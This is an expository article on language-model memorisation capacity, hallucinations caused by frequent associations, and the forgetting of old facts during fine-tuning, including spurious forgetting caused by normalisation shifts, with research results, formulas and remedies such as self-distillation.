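In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, instead of on language. Each token carries 11 bits of information and each string 704, with no pattern that could shorten it. If a model predicts a string well, the string can be compressed, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has memorised. As the number of strings grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the extra precision went unused.

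For a model with 7 billion weights, these estimates give the following totals, if they hold at that size:

| Estimate | Bits per weight | Total | Equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 14 billion bits | 294 million people |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion bits | 147 million people |
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 25 billion bits | 36 million strings |

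The numbers of people come from dividing the total by 47.6, the number of bits in one person's attributes, and leave out the bits needed to store names. The higher and lower estimates are compatible because Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can retrieve from varied sentences, and their models also had to learn the sentences, whereas Morris and colleagues count every bit of a string. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorised random labels reached only 0.78 bits per weight, so no single constant applies to every kind of data and training.

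Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits would cover the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a larger estimate for the database Wikidata, about one trillion weights to memorise every fact. Junk text also reduces how much useful knowledge a model stores. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven parts of junk with one part of useful biographies, with each biography seen 100 times, the model stored one-twentieth as much of the useful text as it did without the junk. When they put a special token in front of the useful text, it stored half as much, so a model can learn which sources to prioritise.

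However, lack of space cannot be the main reason the network gave confident wrong answers about strangers. In the experiment by Zucchet and colleagues, the attributes come to about 59 bits per person, or under 4 million bits for all 64,000 people, and the network had 44 million weights. The same network could learn 83,000 people almost perfectly in the same number of training steps.

### When a common association wins

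A model can also get a fact wrong after learning it, if the question brings up a more common answer. In the three-fact memory, two facts about people born in Oslo outweighed the one about Ilse Marran's birth in Trieste, although it was intact. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* that something similar happens in full-sized models. They treat a transformer as a store of associations between subsequences of a prompt and the words that tend to follow them. A subsequence is some of the prompt's words in their original order. Different subsequences may point to different answers, and the model hallucinates when frequent but misleading ones outweigh those that point to the truth.

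To trace an error, Sun and colleagues look for words that keep the false answer likely when the rest of the prompt is varied at random. They report that this method finds the causes of hallucinations better than standard methods do, and that the training corpus contains evidence of the associations it identifies. Without that check against the corpus, it would be easy to blame frequency for any error after the fact. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes a related effect, "knowledge overshadowing", in which frequent knowledge suppresses the retrieval of related rare facts.

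*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where the prompt rules out the common answer. For example, a model must choose between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, given a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. The answer should be Fermi, but the model may ignore the "not" because "special relativity" is so strongly associated with Einstein.

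They formalise this as a competition between a correct path and a shortcut, each consisting of a cue in the prompt and the task it suggests. Under their assumptions,

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (π_s / π_c) · (q_s / q_c)

where π_s and π_c are the frequencies of the two paths in the pretraining data, and q_s and q_c are the probabilities that each path gives to its own answer. If the shortcut is twenty times as frequent and both paths are equally sure of their answers, the model will prefer the wrong answer by about twenty to one.

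This conclusion depends largely on the assumptions behind it. Hu and colleagues assume that, once the prompt has brought up the two candidates, nothing else in it changes their relative weight. A model that always behaved this way could never follow a "not" in the prompt. They say the assumption suits cues that rarely occur together in training. If the model has often seen the cues together, it may have learned which one matters, and the bias can disappear.

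Tests by Hu and colleagues suggest that the problem is real but varies in size. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, each with a final fact that ruled out one of the two, and gave them to eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models without web search. When the models had only the candidates' names to go on, they chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37 percent of the time. In many of these cases the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so it had the knowledge but failed to apply it. The results don't establish that the frequency of associations in the training data caused the errors, because the researchers could not count those associations.

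The same weakness affects questions that hardly depend on stored facts. Many models recommend walking when told that a car wash is 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, the error rate was 3.6 percent for Gemini, 8.8 for GPT, 16.2 for Claude and 36.4 for DeepSeek.

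## Why does teaching a model new facts make it wrong about old ones?

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model to teach it a task or a style, and their examples often contain facts the model has never learned. As the model learns these facts, it can start to give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

To find out whether new facts are to blame, researchers first have to establish what the model knew beforehand. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, did this for PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, using questions built from the database Wikidata. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. For each prompt they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, then sorted the question by the results:

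| Category | The model's answers | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Most likely answer right in all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right in some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Most likely answer never right, but some samples right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) |
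| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When half the facts were unknown, its accuracy on test questions peaked after it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones, then fell as it learned the rest. The damage was worst when every training example was unknown. In that case, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 96 percent at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, to 56 percent after 50 passes.

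Across the runs, test accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for every 10% of the training set made up of unknown facts that the model had learned. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown examples, long training did little harm.

Learning new facts also made the model worse at kinds of question that were not in the training set. For example, learning where places are could make it worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a habit of giving answers its knowledge did not support. In one experiment, they replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then declined to answer about two-fifths of the test questions, and its accuracy on the rest stayed at 62 percent however long training lasted. This fits the habit explanation but doesn't establish it, because the relabelling also removed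 the new facts the model would have had to store.

### Eight thousand new facts

Kaplan and colleagues recreated this experiment with the open models Qwen 2.5 (1.5 and 7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Each of their 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown training facts gave the country a place is in, a capital city, the language of a work, or the country a work comes from. They kept other highly known facts of the same kinds out of training to measure forgetting.

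During the first one or two passes through the training data, the 1.5-billion-weight model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-back facts peaked at 93 percent. It then began to learn the new facts, and accuracy on the held-back ones fell by about 15 points, levelling off once it had learned the new facts. When the model was trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96 percent. The two larger models ended 11 to 12 points below where they ended when trained only on known facts.

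Accuracy fell more on facts that a model recalled less reliably. Accuracy on "maybe known" facts fell from 64 to 43 percent in the smallest model. Even in the known-only run, accuracy on "weakly known" facts dropped from about 16 percent to 4 or 5. Training on facts the model could already recall easily apparently made barely accessible facts harder to recall.

These percentages count only lost answers, not invented facts about people such as Pavel Dorn. None of the three models reasons at length before answering, and a model that does might recover some of the lost answers.

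### Three explanations and a test

One possible cause is lack of room. If the weights are nearly full, new facts must displace old ones, and the damage should grow with the number of new facts, whatever their subject. Gekhman and colleagues proposed another cause, that the model learns a habit of guessing. Fine-tuning rewards it for answering every question, including those it has no basis for answering, so any unknown facts should do similar harm. A third possible cause is interference, in which learning a new fact disturbs the stored facts that most resemble it and leaves the others unchanged.

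Kaplan and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by inventing places and assigning each one a real country. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions were otherwise identical, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by between 0 and 4 points with identifiers, at every scale from a thousand facts to a million.

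They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal vectors for each kind resembled its vectors for real cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Forgetting followed the same order:

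| New places (10,000 facts) | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like places | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Using invented countries or random codes as the answers made little difference. The model still lost 38 to 41 points after learning a million name-like places, and about 4 after learning a million identifiers.

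This is strong evidence that lack of room isn't the cause in this model, since a million identifiers take up at least as much storage as a million names. But lack of room can matter in other models. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a model with only 6 million weights on 100 billion tokens, which brought it close to its storage limit. When they fine-tuned it on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on far less text for its size improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

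The test is less decisive against the habit explanation. A model might learn to guess only after strings that begin with "Loc_", while a habit picked up on name-like places would carry over to real ones. A change inside the network is stronger evidence against this explanation. Kaplan and colleagues found that the vectors for real places in a middle layer moved by about 5 percent, in cosine distance, while the model learned the format. The movement stopped there with identifiers but continued to 11 percent with name-like places. So learning the new names changed how the model represented the old ones, as we would expect from interference. A habit could still add to the damage, particularly on the unrelated questions that Gekhman and colleagues tested.

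### Two overlapping keys

The associative memory from the first section shows why similarity matters. When the model trains on a new fact, gradient descent adds to the memory's matrix, and the change affects every stored fact whose key overlaps with the new one. Kaplan and colleagues show that one training step changes the score of an answer y for an old subject by approximately

η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ρ

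Here η is the learning rate, u_y is the vector for answer y, u_a is the vector for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average of all the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. Angle brackets denote the dot product of two vectors. The overlap between the two subjects' keys, ρ, is the only term that depends on the old subject.

Suppose the memory holds one fact, that Milan is in Italy, and the only possible answers are Italy and Greece. All vectors have length one, and the two answer vectors are at right angles. Milan then scores 1 for Italy and 0 for Greece. Suppose also that the key for Bergadena overlaps with Milan's by 0.8. Before any training on Bergadena, it scores 0.8 for Italy and 0 for Greece.

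Next, we teach the memory that Bergadena is in Greece. Each training step raises the score for Greece and lowers the score for Italy by the same amount. Each score has to move by 0.9 for Greece to lead by 1, and Milan's scores move by 0.8 of that, or 0.72. If we instead used an identifier whose key overlaps with Milan's by only 0.2, each score would have to move by 0.6, and Milan's scores would move by 0.12.

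| Fact learned | Milan's score for Italy | Milan's score for Greece |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Bergadena is in Greece | 0.28 | 0.72 |

After the model learns about Bergadena, it wrongly places Milan in Greece. When the two cities overlap more, training has to overcome a stronger wrong answer about Bergadena, and more of the correction also affects Milan. Fine-tuning doesn't fix this error because its data doesn't include Milan.

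With many new facts, the pushes go in different directions and partly cancel. What remains grows with the square root of S, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the chance of forgetting as

P(forget) ≈ g(m / (η√(S/d)))

where m is the lead the correct answer had before fine-tuning, d is the length of the key vectors in numbers, and g is a decreasing function. Four times as many new facts would thus push twice as hard on each old one. An answer with a small lead flips sooner, which would explain why the "maybe known" facts suffered more.

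However, the formula fails if the measured similarities are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 would make S at least twenty times as large as 10,000 name-like places could, yet the identifiers caused less forgetting. One possible reason is that the internal vectors share a large component that has little to do with which fact the model retrieves. Kaplan and colleagues use the formula only to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting, and they list its other simplifications. For example, it keeps the keys fixed, although their own measurements show the vectors moving, and the proof assumes that no two new facts have the same answer.

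### Which old facts are at risk?

Similar names are only one reason that teaching a model a new fact can make it wrong about an old one. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught four models with 2 to 31 billion weights false versions of real facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon, then retested them on connected facts they had previously gotten right. When the subjects of the false fact and the connected fact had nearly identical names, the models got the connected fact wrong 64 percent of the time, compared with about 35 percent when the names were dissimilar. But less than 1 percent of the pairs had nearly identical names, so such names explain few of the errors.

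A better predictor was how many other facts mention the old fact's answer. In all four models, facts with popular answers were more likely to go wrong. This is consistent with the interference explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues measured similarity between internal vectors, and two cities can have similar vectors without sharing any letters. But it means a developer can't identify the facts at risk by comparing names.

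How much accuracy falls on old facts also depends on how the question is worded. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, worked mainly with a 1.5-billion-weight model and biographies of invented people. They trained it on reasoning questions about people it didn't know, then tested it on variants of those questions about people it already knew. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points when the wording was similar to the training questions, even if the meaning was different, but by 6 or 7 points when the wording was different, even if the meaning was the same.

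They also found that the model paid less attention to the person's name after learning unknown facts, and so relied more on the rest of the question. When Dang and colleagues added a penalty that held the attention layers' outputs steady, the model forgot less. But shared wording can't be the whole cause, since the random identifiers appeared in the same question as the real places and did little harm.

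The harm was also greater when every fact of one type was new. For instance, accuracy fell faster when all the universities in the training data were unknown than when some were known.

### Keeping the old answers

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. For a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts, they use self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model acts as a teacher. They train the model on known facts for one pass, freeze a copy, and continue training on the full set with the loss

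L = L_task + λ · τ² · KL(softmax(z_teacher/τ) ‖ softmax(z_student/τ))

L_task is the usual next-token loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's and is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The z's are the two models' scores, τ is a temperature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program averages the penalty over the tokens in the batch. Kaplan and colleagues set λ to 1 and τ to 0.5.

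A teacher that doesn't know a fact can still help a student learn it. In the simplest case, where λ and τ are both 1, the total loss on a new fact is lowest when the student gives half its probability to the new answer and divides the other half as the teacher would. The new answer still ranks first, but training stops increasing its lead. In the Milan example, the student retains the old fact as long as Greece's lead for Bergadena stays below 0.45.

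The table shows how accurate the 1.5-billion-weight model was at the end of training under each method, with the best setting Kaplan and colleagues found for each of the alternatives that restrict the weights:

| Method | Held-back old facts | New facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78% | 95% |
| Shrinking all weights (weight decay) | 80% | 91% |
| Penalty for moving away from an earlier copy's weights | 81% | 95% |
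| Stronger penalty on weights important for known facts | 83% | 95% |
| Small added matrices instead of full training (LoRA) | 83% | 95% |
| Self-distillation | 91% | 93% |
| Training attention layers only | 93% | 1% |

Self-distillation limited the drop from the 93 percent peak to about 2 points. The methods that restrict changes to the weights helped much less, probably because they limit the size of a change regardless of which answers it affects. Holding steady the probabilities of the teacher's 76 most likely tokens, which are the ones that compete to be the answer, worked about as well as using the whole vocabulary. Doing the same with 76 random tokens had no effect.

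The other remedy is to train only the attention layers, which suits a developer who wants to teach a task but no facts. The model still learned the question format, and it kept its old facts, apparently because it learned so few new ones. The method is less reliable in larger models. In the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, training all the attention weights still taught enough new facts to cause forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one matrix in each attention layer.

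Both remedies also helped on more ordinary data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses in which facts appear only incidentally. They tested it on 229 factual questions, and another model judged its responses to 200 instructions against reference answers:

| Method | Old facts at the end | Fall from the highest score in any run | Responses preferred |
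| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fine-tuning | 82% | | 39% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

The 7.4-point fall overstates the forgetting, because accuracy first rose during ordinary fine-tuning and ended only 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where it started. The preference scores vary by one or two points from run to run, so self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning are effectively tied on quality.

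Including old material in training is another way to protect it. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model lost 24 of the 43 identifier codes it had known for terms in a catalogue of gene functions, but the risk of losing a code was 90 percent lower for terms in the fine-tuning data. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts only, then on known ones. When the known facts made up a fifth of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and it improved even for types of fact missing from the final batch.

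A developer without the original training data can have the model generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues sampled text from a model before fine-tuning it, then penalised changes in its predictions on that text during training. This almost eliminated forgetting when a Llama model with one billion weights learned to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The choice of material can matter. Zhang and colleagues applied a similar penalty to a small set of facts while teaching a model false ones. Without the penalty, 80 percent of connected facts went wrong in a model with 9 billion weights. The penalty reduced this to 75 percent when applied to random facts and 68 percent when applied to popular ones.

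None of these experiments shows that a model can keep learning facts indefinitely. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a model with 4 billion weights twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact by repeating a single statement, the model finished by answering 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 percent correctly. Whether the model remembered an earlier fact depended almost entirely on how they taught the later facts, rather than on how they had taught that one. Repetition also changed the weights more, so variety itself may not explain all of the improvement.

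Distillation did worse than varied examples in this experiment, at 13 to 31 percent. The teacher had the new fact in its prompt and the student learned from the teacher's predictions, so the method differed from the one Kaplan and colleagues used. Even the best result in the experiment left more than half of the questions about earlier facts unanswered or wrong after only twenty additions. In the runs with repeated statements, when the model failed every question about a fact, about two-thirds of its wrong answers contained something from a fact it had learned later. The old facts may not have been erased, though. When Palit and colleagues fine-tuned their small transformer on new facts alone, recall of some old facts collapsed and then returned as training continued.

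## When is a forgotten fact erased, and when is it only hidden by normalisation?

When a model gives a wrong answer after fine-tuning, the right one may still be in its weights. Researchers call it spurious forgetting when a model can no longer retrieve a fact it still stores. To distinguish this from real loss, they change the model without adding any information about the fact and check whether the right answer comes back.

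### Ten percent recall with the facts still stored

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran such a test with invented biographies. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within 150 steps. They then trained saved copies of the model for one pass on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. Training on one half can't reveal the answers to the other, yet copies from the first 150 steps answered nearly all of the other half correctly, and a copy from the end of fine-tuning still got 96 percent.

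Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a particular task. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the training on the old questions had, which suggests they were undoing that training. Freezing the lowest layers during fine-tuning raised accuracy on the old questions from 11 to 44 percent, and mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77 percent.

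Task alignment is a loose idea, however. It doesn't clearly explain why practice on one set of questions should ruin answers to the other, since both sets covered the same kinds of fact. Palit and colleagues found a more specific mechanism in a case where the old facts came back without any practice.

### A collapse that reverses itself

Their transformer learned the biographies of two sets of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as birthplace, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, one for A and the other for B. If Trieste is in A's half, nobody in B was born there.

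Once the model knew every fact, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people and never showed it the old ones again. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A and B declined slowly. When they came only from B's half, recall of B changed little at first, but recall of A went through three phases:

- **Collapse.** Recall dropped to 12 percent within about 50 steps, before the model had learned most of the new facts.
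- **Recovery.** Recall partly returned as the model learned the new facts.
- **Erosion.** Recall then declined slowly, to 29 percent after 1,200 steps.

This transformer had only attention layers. In one that also had feed-forward layers, as ordinary language models do, recall of A fell less. It dropped to 53 percent at step 30, climbed back to 93 percent, and then gradually declined to about 75 percent.

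Even at the lowest point of the collapse, the attention-only model still held information about who was born where. For 86 percent of the facts in A, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in A's half. If Ilse Marran were in A, the model would typically still rank Trieste above Vienna and every other city in that half, but a city from B's half, such as Oslo, would now rank above Trieste.

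### How one push moves every old fact

To explain this, Palit and colleagues use a trained version of the associative memory from the first section, in which all keys share a part μ and any two overlap by about α. It turns a key into probabilities for the answers in two steps:

h = W₁k

p = softmax(W₂ · √d · h/‖h‖)

The first matrix of weights, W₁, turns the key into a hidden vector h with d numbers. RMS normalisation rescales h to √d · h/‖h‖, and the second matrix, W₂, turns the result into a score for each answer. The simulations used d = 128, α = 0.5 and 32 possible answers, 16 in each half. Sets A and B and the new set held 128 facts each.

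Training on the new facts changes W₁, and the hidden vector of every old fact changes with it. For an old fact a, the rate of change is

dhₐ/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · kₐ) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

where n is the number of new facts and δ_b is the gradient of new fact b's loss with respect to its hidden vector, so that moving against δ_b reduces the error. The average of these gradients is δ̄. The approximation replaces each overlap k_b · kₐ with α, so nothing on the right-hand side depends on the old fact. All the old vectors therefore move in the same direction at the same speed, which Palit and colleagues call the common shift.

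The average δ̄ is large only if the errors of the new facts have something in common. At the start of fine-tuning, the model spreads its predictions for new people over both halves of the answers. All the correct answers are in B's half, so the average correction moves predictions towards that half, while the shifts towards particular answers largely cancel.

The common push also acts much faster than any effect specific to one fact. A new fact's own error affects its hidden vector with a weight of 1/n, or 1/128, whereas the average error affects every vector with a weight of α, or 1/2. The model therefore learns which half contains the new answers well before it learns the answers themselves.

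The shift is the same for every old fact, so it always raises the scores of the answers in B's half. This does little harm to facts in B, whose correct answers also rise, but for facts in A it pushes wrong answers from B's half above the correct ones. At the lowest point of the collapse, 82 percent of the model's answers about A came from B's half, and these tended to be the answers most common among the new facts.

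### How normalisation enlarges the shift and then reverses it

We can split a hidden vector into a common part of size s, produced by the shift, and an individual part of size σ at right angles to it. The length of the vector is then √(s² + σ²). Normalisation fixes this length, so a larger shift leaves less room for the individual part. With σ = 1, the shares of the fixed length are:

| Size of the shift | Common part after normalisation | Individual part after normalisation |
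| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

Suppose the individual part of Ilse Marran's vector adds to the score for Trieste and the common part adds equally strongly to the score for Oslo. With a shift of 3, Oslo scores three times as high as Trieste. When the shift falls to 0.5, Trieste scores twice as high as Oslo, although nothing specific to Marran has changed. These numbers exaggerate the effect, because the individual parts in the simulation shrank by only about a third.

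Dividing a vector by its length can't by itself change which answer comes first in this model, because it rescales all the scores equally. Oslo would outrank Trieste at a shift of 3 without normalisation too. Normalisation matters because it changes how the shift develops during training:

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

Because of the factor α, the shift grows faster when keys share more and doesn't grow when they share nothing. Everything outside the inner brackets is positive, so the sign of the difference inside them determines whether the shift grows or shrinks.

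The shared margin, γ_sh, measures how much the common direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's current predictions. It starts positive because moving towards B's half improves the predictions. It drops to almost zero once the predictions are in that half, because the common direction can't pick out the right answer within it.

The individual margin, γ_ind, measures the same thing for the individual parts of the new vectors. It is negative while those parts favour wrong answers, as they do for people the model has not yet learned about, and positive once they favour the right ones. This term exists only because of normalisation. While the individual parts favour wrong answers, the model reduces its loss by weakening their influence, and normalisation lets it do so by enlarging the shift. With σ = 1, s = 0.5, γ_sh = 0 and γ_ind = −1, the difference is +0.5 and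 the shift grows. As s grows, it grows faster, until it reaches about 0.7σ, so normalisation makes the loss of access to A worse.

Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift hides correct answers instead. If s is 3 and γ_ind has risen to +1, the difference is −3, and gradient descent reduces the shift. Training on the new people also moves the old vectors back, because their keys contain the same shared part, and this restores facts about the old people.

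The shift moves towards a resting size of σγ_sh/γ_ind, which is close to zero when the shared margin is small. But it may never reach that size, because the force driving it fades as the errors on the new facts vanish. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to ds/dt = αγ_sh, which has no term that reverses the shift when the model learns the new facts.

Before simplification, the equation reproduced the measured shift to within 1 percent of its range. This match confirms that Palit and colleagues accounted for the forces correctly. But they could not have used the equation to predict the run in advance, because they gave it margins measured at every step.

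### Removing one ingredient at a time

Palit and colleagues then changed the minimal model to see which of its features the three phases depend on:

| Change to the minimal model | Recall of A during fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| None | Falls to 17%, recovers to about 55%, then erodes |
| Keys share little or nothing | Gradual decline only |
| New answers come from both halves | Gradual decline only |
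| No normalisation, or a function that cuts off negative values in its place | Collapses and never recovers |

When the new answers came from both halves, the old vectors moved together almost as far as before, but the push towards one half was only a tenth as large. So a shift the vectors share is harmless unless it favours particular answers.

They also edited the trained weights without changing the training. At the lowest point of the collapse, they removed the part of the change in W₁ that acts on μ and kept the rest. Recall of A rose from 17 to 100 percent. After about 1,000 steps, the same edit raised it from 55 to only 91 percent, so by then the model had lost some facts that undoing the shift could not restore.

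This lasting damage comes from interference between individual keys, as in the last section. Each old vector drifts towards the answers of the new facts whose keys overlap most with its own, and no term in the drift equations reverses this. When the model got a fact in A wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

Preventing the collapse does not prevent the erosion. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared part from every update during training, recall of A never collapsed, but after 5,000 steps it was 45 percent, compared with 51 percent when they let the collapse happen. Mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into every batch raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17 to 50 percent, but raised their final recall only from 54 to 62 percent.

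Palit and colleagues removed the shift from the transformers' scores by calculating the average change in the scores for all the facts in A about one attribute, then subtracting it from each fact's scores. An average over 2,000 people doesn't reveal where Ilse Marran was born, yet subtracting it raised recall at the bottom of the collapse from 53 to 99 percent in the transformer with feed-forward layers. It also removed the collapse in the attention-only model.

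The timing also fits. Across different learning rates and batch sizes, the attention-only model reached its lowest point between step 34 and step 100, but it had always learned between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, it reached that point only after learning 89 percent of their facts. In the minimal model, fewer new facts also delayed the turning point relative to learning, and the shift still peaked when the individual margin turned positive.

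However, Palit and colleagues removed normalisation only from the minimal model. Their interventions are strong evidence that a common shift hides the old facts in transformers, but the evidence that normalisation reverses this shift in transformers is indirect.

### An ordinary language model

Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights. They tracked 422 real facts, such as where companies have their headquarters. The model initially got 87 percent of them right. One set of new facts gave 250 invented people random employers, birth cities, nationalities and languages. The other gave the manufacturers of real products that the model didn't know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

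To undo the shift, they compared each weight matrix with its state before fine-tuning and removed the largest component of the change. This component typically accounted for about 15 percent of the change's squared size.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, component removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, component removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
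| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random component of the same size did not change recall of the old facts, so the restored answers depended on which component was removed.

With invented people, recall collapsed and then partly recovered, as in the small transformers. With real products, it kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the names, because a car's name suggests its maker while an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer. The common direction therefore keeps helping with the products, the shared margin stays positive, and training does not push the model to reverse the shift. The edit suggests that many of these old product facts were still only hidden.

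If this explanation is right, when new facts follow a pattern, the pattern helps the model learn them quickly but also keeps the old facts inaccessible. However, the two sets differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the pattern's effect, and Palit and colleagues tested only one pretrained model. They expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data.

The edit is not yet a practical repair either, because it also removes much of what the model has just learned. But it works better than stopping the training early. The edited model recalled 66 percent of the new facts about products and 79 percent of the old facts. When the unedited model reached 66 percent on the new facts during training, it recalled 72 percent of the old ones.

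### Does normalisation make a model overconfident?

Normalisation could also contribute to hallucination more directly. If the length of a hidden vector reflects how strongly the input matches something in memory, normalisation discards that information, and the model could answer as confidently from weak evidence as from strong evidence.

Suppose the memory scores Trieste 0.2 and Oslo 0.4 for one stranger, and 0.02 and 0.04 for another. If the network multiplies all scores by ten before the softmax, Oslo gets a probability of 88 percent for the first stranger and 55 percent for the second. If it first rescales each pair of scores to length one, Oslo gets 99 percent for both.

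There appears to be no direct evidence that this makes real language models overconfident. The closest test suggests the opposite, because removing normalisation made GPT-2 models more overconfident. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the normalisation layers one at a time, replacing division by each vector's own size with division by a fixed average, and fine-tuned the model after each removal. The models predicted text almost as well as before. In GPT-2 Medium, entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 2 to 3.4 percentage points.

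One reason is that a trained model can use normalisation to lower its confidence. The 2024 paper *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* describes neurons in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 and the larger LLaMA 2 7B that write mostly in directions with little direct effect on the scores. They make the hidden vector longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the probabilities become more even. The arithmetic is the same as for the common shift, where a part of size 3 reduced a part of size 1 to 0.32, but here the added part favours no answer. When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation, these neurons no longer had any effect.

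Their result doesn't rule the idea out. GPT-2 had learned to rely on normalisation throughout pretraining, so removing it afterwards may have broken a control on confidence that a model trained without normalisation would have built differently. They also measured confidence on ordinary text, not on questions about unfamiliar people. They suspect that losing these neurons explains only part of the rise in overconfidence.

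In a small theoretical model, normalisation makes predictions more confident after a true statement than after a false one. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on pairs of statements that were either both true or both filled in at random. When the first statement matches what the model has memorised, parts of the hidden vector cancel and it becomes shorter. Normalisation then enlarges what remains, so the model predicts the second answer more confidently. After a false statement, the vector is longer, and the model spreads probability more evenly across possible answers.

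Normalisation preserves a vector's direction, so a network can also record the strength of evidence there. The forum post *Finding the uncertainty vector in gpt2 scale transformers* describes a model that uses one of the 768 numbers in its final vector this way. When that number dominates, the model defaults to predicting words by how common they are. Neurons that respond to a specific fact can push the number towards certainty, and neurons that respond to ambiguous text can push it towards uncertainty.

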